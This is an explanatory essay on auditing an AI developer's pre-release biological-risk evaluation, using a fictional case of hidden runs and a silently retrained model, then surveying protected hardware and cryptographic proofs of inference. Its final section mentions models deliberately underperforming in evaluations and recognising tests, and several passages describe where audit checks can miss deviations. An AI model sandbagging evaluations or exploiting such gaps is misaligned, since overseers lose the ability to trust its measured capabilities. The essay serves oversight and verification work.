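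The same idea can protect the 6,000 transcripts. The developer hashes each transcript, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It deposits that final hash outside the company on March 13. When the auditor asks for transcript 4,117, the developer hands it over with 13 other hashes, which are enough to recompute the deposited hash. The developer therefore can't rewrite an embarrassing transcript after learning that the auditor has picked it.

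Hashing protects false records as well as true ones. Someone could invent a transcript on March 12 and hash it the same evening, and a run that nobody logged leaves no gap in the log. Wirecard's auditor accepted confirmations from people with a motive to forge them, and a forged file with a valid hash is no more reliable than those confirmations. In this attestation, the auditor therefore compares the evaluation team's records with others that the team doesn't control.

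The three executives who approve releases digitally sign a memo that includes the hash of the results report, so the auditor can confirm that they received the final report and not an earlier draft. A signature doesn't show whether they read it, so the auditor interviews them separately. All three remember that the score was about 40%, and two can name the score that would have stopped the release. The log shows that the last run ended on March 13 and the report was final on March 16, the day before the decision. The auditor accepts the assertions about timing and about the result reaching the decision-makers.

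### A late change to the model

The auditor computes the hash of the weights file used in the tests and gets 9f2c…41ab. It then picks several of the servers that answer customers and hashes the weights there, instead of accepting a hash from the developer. The result is e07d…c3f8 on each of them.

Files with different hashes can still contain the same model. Developers often compress a model before release so that it costs less to run, and this changes every hash. The auditor can then repeat the compression on the tested file and check whether the result matches the released file. Here, the developer had trained the model further, not compressed it. On March 20, three days after the release decision, an engineer gave it further training because it was refusing too many harmless biology questions, and saved the new version under the old file name. The release system compared only file names,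 so it did not detect the change.

Matching hashes wouldn't have been enough either, because models with the same weights can have different safeguards, as the GPT-6.2 Astra variants did. The developer should also hash the system prompt, the filters and the settings that affect the model's answers.

Outsiders can't currently make this check. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at whether an outsider could connect the model name that a provider's servers return, the version in its safety report and the content policy for that version. It found no complete chain at any of nine providers. Anthropic provided part of the chain by naming the exact version it had evaluated.

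### Twelve missing runs

To look for unreported runs, the auditor reconciles the register with the records of the compute scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the company's processors. For each job, the scheduler records who submitted it, when it started and stopped, which settings it used and whether it finished normally. The auditor gets these records directly from the infrastructure team, because the evaluation team could leave out jobs it wanted to hide.

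1. The auditor collects the records of all 48,300 jobs that ran from March 2 to 24.
2. It keeps the jobs that opened the files containing the biology tasks. Searching by job name would be useless, since anyone hiding a run could call it something else. This leaves 72 jobs.
3. It looks for a job behind each of the 60 registered runs and finds all of them, so the developer did not invent any.
4. It looks for a registered run behind each of the 72 jobs. Twelve have none.

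The twelve jobs would have covered 240 tasks. In the reported runs, the model solved 96 of these and failed 144. If it solved all 144 in the missing runs, its total would rise from 480 to 624, which is over the threshold, so the auditor has to find out what happened to the twelve jobs.

Seven of the jobs stopped within four minutes because of hardware errors, before the model had answered anything. The other five finished normally after about two hours. An engineer says those five were trials of a repair to the launcher. That may well be true, but an automatic clean-up deleted their transcripts after 14 days, so the auditor can't read the results.

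The attester can still work out how much the five jobs could matter. They covered 100 tasks, 60 of which the model failed in the reported runs. Even if it solved all 60, its total would be 540 of 1,200, or 45%. This limit holds only because the scheduler's records show that the five jobs used the protocol's settings. If the engineer had been trying out a stronger prompt, a high score on those 100 tasks would have suggested that the model could also do better on the other 1,100.

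The auditor would not have found these jobs by comparing total computing time. The 60 registered runs each used eight processors for two hours, or 960 processor-hours in total. If the company has 20,000 processors, it has about 10.6 million processor-hours available over the same 22 days, so the evaluation used less than 0.01% of them.

The scheduler would also miss tasks that staff sent to a copy of the model already running for other purposes, because this doesn't create a new job. The auditor therefore searches the request logs of the company's internal servers for distinctive phrases from 50 of the tasks, and finds no runs beyond the 72 jobs. An employee could still have reworded the tasks or used a machine that keeps no logs, so the auditor has to assume some good faith.

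### Re-scoring and re-performance

The developer benefits from failed tasks, so the auditor concentrates on the 720 tasks that the model reportedly failed. The model would reach the threshold if 120 of these had been wrongly scored as failures. The auditor picks 60 of the 720 at random, and its biologist re-scores all five attempts at each, 300 transcripts in total, without seeing the original scores.

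She disagrees about one task, where the scoring software marked a correct answer wrong because the model used unusual notation. By the kind of arithmetic auditors use for samples of invoices, one error in 60 gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 7.7%. That would be at most 55 of the 720 tasks, which would bring the model's total to at most 535.

The scoring errors and the missing runs each leave the model below the threshold, but the auditor also has to consider them together. If the model solved all 60 doubtful tasks in the missing runs, and the scorer wrongly failed 7.7% of the remaining 660, the total would be 591, only nine tasks below the threshold. If the developer had reported 495 solved tasks instead of 480, the auditor would have needed a larger sample.

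The auditor then re-performs part of the evaluation. It picks 120 tasks at random and runs the tested version of the model on them, with the protocol's tools and five attempts per task. The model solved 48 of these tasks in the developer's run and solves 52 in the auditor's. It solves nine tasks that it had failed before and fails five that it had solved.

Some changes are inevitable because the model doesn't give identical answers each time. If chance is the only cause, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as nine to five happens about 42% of the time. Before starting, the auditor had decided to investigate any split that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which for 14 changes means twelve to two or more uneven. The settings files also match the protocol, so the auditor accepts the assertion about tools and effort. A small difference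 in effort could still go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

Finally, the auditor runs the same 120 tasks on the released version, which solves 58 of them, or 48%. With a sample of 120, the score on the full suite could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 57%, so the developer can't use this result to show that the released version scores below 50%. The extra training reduced refusals, which the protocol counts as failures, so a higher score would not be surprising.

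### Grading the faults and writing the opinion

The late change is a failure of design, because comparing file names could not reveal that someone had replaced the file, even if everyone followed the release procedure. This failure is a material weakness because it let a materially false claim reach the public.

The missing runs are a failure in how a control operated. The developer had a suitable control, the weekly comparison of the register with the computing jobs, but the last signed sheet is from early February. The developer argues that this is only a significant deficiency because the five completed runs couldn't have changed the result. But the grade depends on what could have happened, and nothing would have stopped an employee from running the whole suite several times without registering the runs and reporting the lowest score. The auditor should grade this as a material weakness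 too.

The two faults affect the opinion differently. Because of the late change, the published sentence is false. The missing runs leave a gap in the evidence, but the gap is too small to alter the conclusion about the tested version. The draft opinion reads:

> We examined the developer's statement that it ran its biological-risk evaluations on the final model before release, with full elicitation, and that the model stayed below the threshold. We judged the statement against the developer's own protocol of March 2, and did not assess whether that protocol is a good test of biological risk. In our opinion, the statement is materially false. The developer tested one version of the model from March 9 to 13, trained it further on March 20 and released the new version on March 24. The protocol required it to repeat the evaluation, but it did not, so we do not know whether the released version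 would stay below the threshold. In all material respects, the developer tested the earlier version as the protocol required, scored it correctly and gave the result to the people who approved the release before they decided. Twelve runs were missing from its register. Seven of them produced no answers, and five finished, but the developer no longer has the transcripts. We concluded that these five runs could not have brought the earlier version to the threshold. We found two material weaknesses. The release system did not check that the released model was the tested one, and nobody noticed the unregistered runs.

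The auditor's 48% doesn't change this opinion, because the auditor ran only a tenth of the suite, in April, and the claim is about the developer's own evaluation before release. The developer could run the full evaluation now and publish a corrected statement, which the auditor could then examine.

It would have been much better to compare the hashes on March 23. The check takes minutes, and repeating the evaluation would have delayed the release by about a week.

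If the developer had retested the new version before approving it and had registered every run, the auditor could have given a clean opinion. The opinion would state that the developer evaluated the released model under its protocol before deciding to release it, and reported the result fairly in all material respects. It should also include the model's hash, so that readers know the opinion no longer applies once the developer changes the model.

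### Running the evaluation in protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area with encrypted memory, which is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens there. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, but it is a machine's record, not an auditor's conclusion.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this technology to AI benchmarks. The developer sends the encrypted model to the protected area, and the auditor sends the encrypted tasks and scoring program. Neither sees the other's material. The protected area runs the benchmark and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, tasks and program to the score. The statement then goes into a public log. Customers can later use a copy of the model in similar hardware and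 check that its hash matches the one in the statement. If the model has been compressed, the hardware can sign a statement that one file is the compressed version of the other.

The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on three standard benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. Because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips normally used for AI, it produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the slower speed, one machine would take about five months to produce 6,000 transcripts of 4,096 tokens each.

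Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices suggest that this figure leaves out the cost of the protection. They list $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected version and $0.12 for the GPU, or 48 times as much. The compressed model answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. In a safety evaluation, a drop of that size could make a dangerous model score below the threshold.

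Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off, using up to eight GPUs and models with up to 397 billion parameters. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3% and badly configured ones by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, so an independent replication would be useful. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described protected computing on several GPUs at once as unsupported. Getting the signed statement took about 1.2 seconds in tests reported in *EnclaveX* (2026).

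Security is a bigger concern than speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards hardware with very low overhead, even if that means giving up resistance to physical attacks. This may be acceptable when a hospital rents a machine from a cloud company that has no interest in attacking it. In an audit, however, the developer under examination may own the building, the machine and the model, so the evaluation should run in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. As a further precaution, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on hardware from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which to trust, but one compromised system would then be enough to leak the model or the tasks.

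The released model has to run in protected hardware too, or customers can't compare its hash with the tested model's. Some services already work this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved.

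### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with a given hash had produced particular answers. An auditor checking these proofs relies on the mathematics and doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer.

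The early proofs were far too slow for a real evaluation. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, although checking the proof took under three seconds. Each token needs its own proof, so a 4,000-token answer would have taken more than four months if the proofs ran one after another. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key. South and colleagues suggested giving answers immediately and proving them later, or proving only those that somebody challenges. An auditor could request such proofs for a random sample of transcripts.

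Costs have since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. If each transcript were that long, proving all 6,000 would cost about $384 and take one GPU six and a half days. The proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. An auditor could easily accept that overhead for one evaluation, but a company might not want it on every customer request.

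Solberg's system isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model's weights. If each evaluation covered 6,000 transcripts, a developer would pass that number during its fourth. The proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text collection, that version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. If the developer released the original, the proof would concern a slightly different model.

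Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg reports that FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. But it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks one of them. Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation.

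Most models choose their words partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover both that choice and hidden prompts without changing how providers run their models. So far, Song has produced full proofs only for much smaller models.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives less certainty. The provider commits to every intermediate step of the computation and then reveals only a few. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds. The method resembles an auditor's sampling and probably has the same weakness, which is that a small enough deviation can go undetected.

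The table shows which assertions each technique could support.

| Assertion | Protected hardware | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation took place | Yes | Yes |
| It came before the decision to release | In part: it can date the result but not the decision | No |
| The model tested was the model released | Yes, if customers' answers also come from protected hardware | Yes, if customers' answers also come with proofs |
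| Tools and effort matched the protocol | Yes, for everything that runs inside the protected area | In part: prompts and answers, but not web searches or other tools |
| The scoring was correct | Yes, if software does the scoring | Only if the proof includes the scoring |
| The developer reported every relevant run | No | No |
| The result reached the people who decided | No | No |

In the fictional case, either technique would have exposed the late change as soon as customers could check the model, but not the missing runs, because even a perfect proof of one run shows nothing about the others.

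### What a clean opinion would leave open

South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." The fictional tasks might test textbook knowledge when the real obstacle for an amateur is laboratory skill. The model could then be dangerous even though it failed 60% of them, or harmless even if it passed most. The auditor also doesn't examine the choice of 50% as the threshold, which is a scientific judgment.

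The elicitation could be weak even though the developer followed the protocol exactly. The protocol counts refusals as failures, so a model that refuses questions it could answer gets a low score. Someone who later gets around the refusals would have a more capable assistant than the score suggests. Five attempts may also be too few, and the protocol includes no fine-tuning. A customer with better tools than the developer's evaluation team could get better results from the same weights.

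Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that outside verifiers should test models with their own methods instead of only confirming that developers do what they claim. Such testing would address weak tasks and elicitation if the verifier's own tests are good. It wouldn't replace the audit, because it wouldn't show whether the developer had hidden twelve runs.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance in evaluations among the problems facing audits. The transcripts record what the model did in March under test conditions, and neither a matching hash nor a proof can show that it performed as well as it could. If the model's output in 40 of the 300 re-scored transcripts includes a remark that the task looks like a test, the auditor should report that number next to its opinion.
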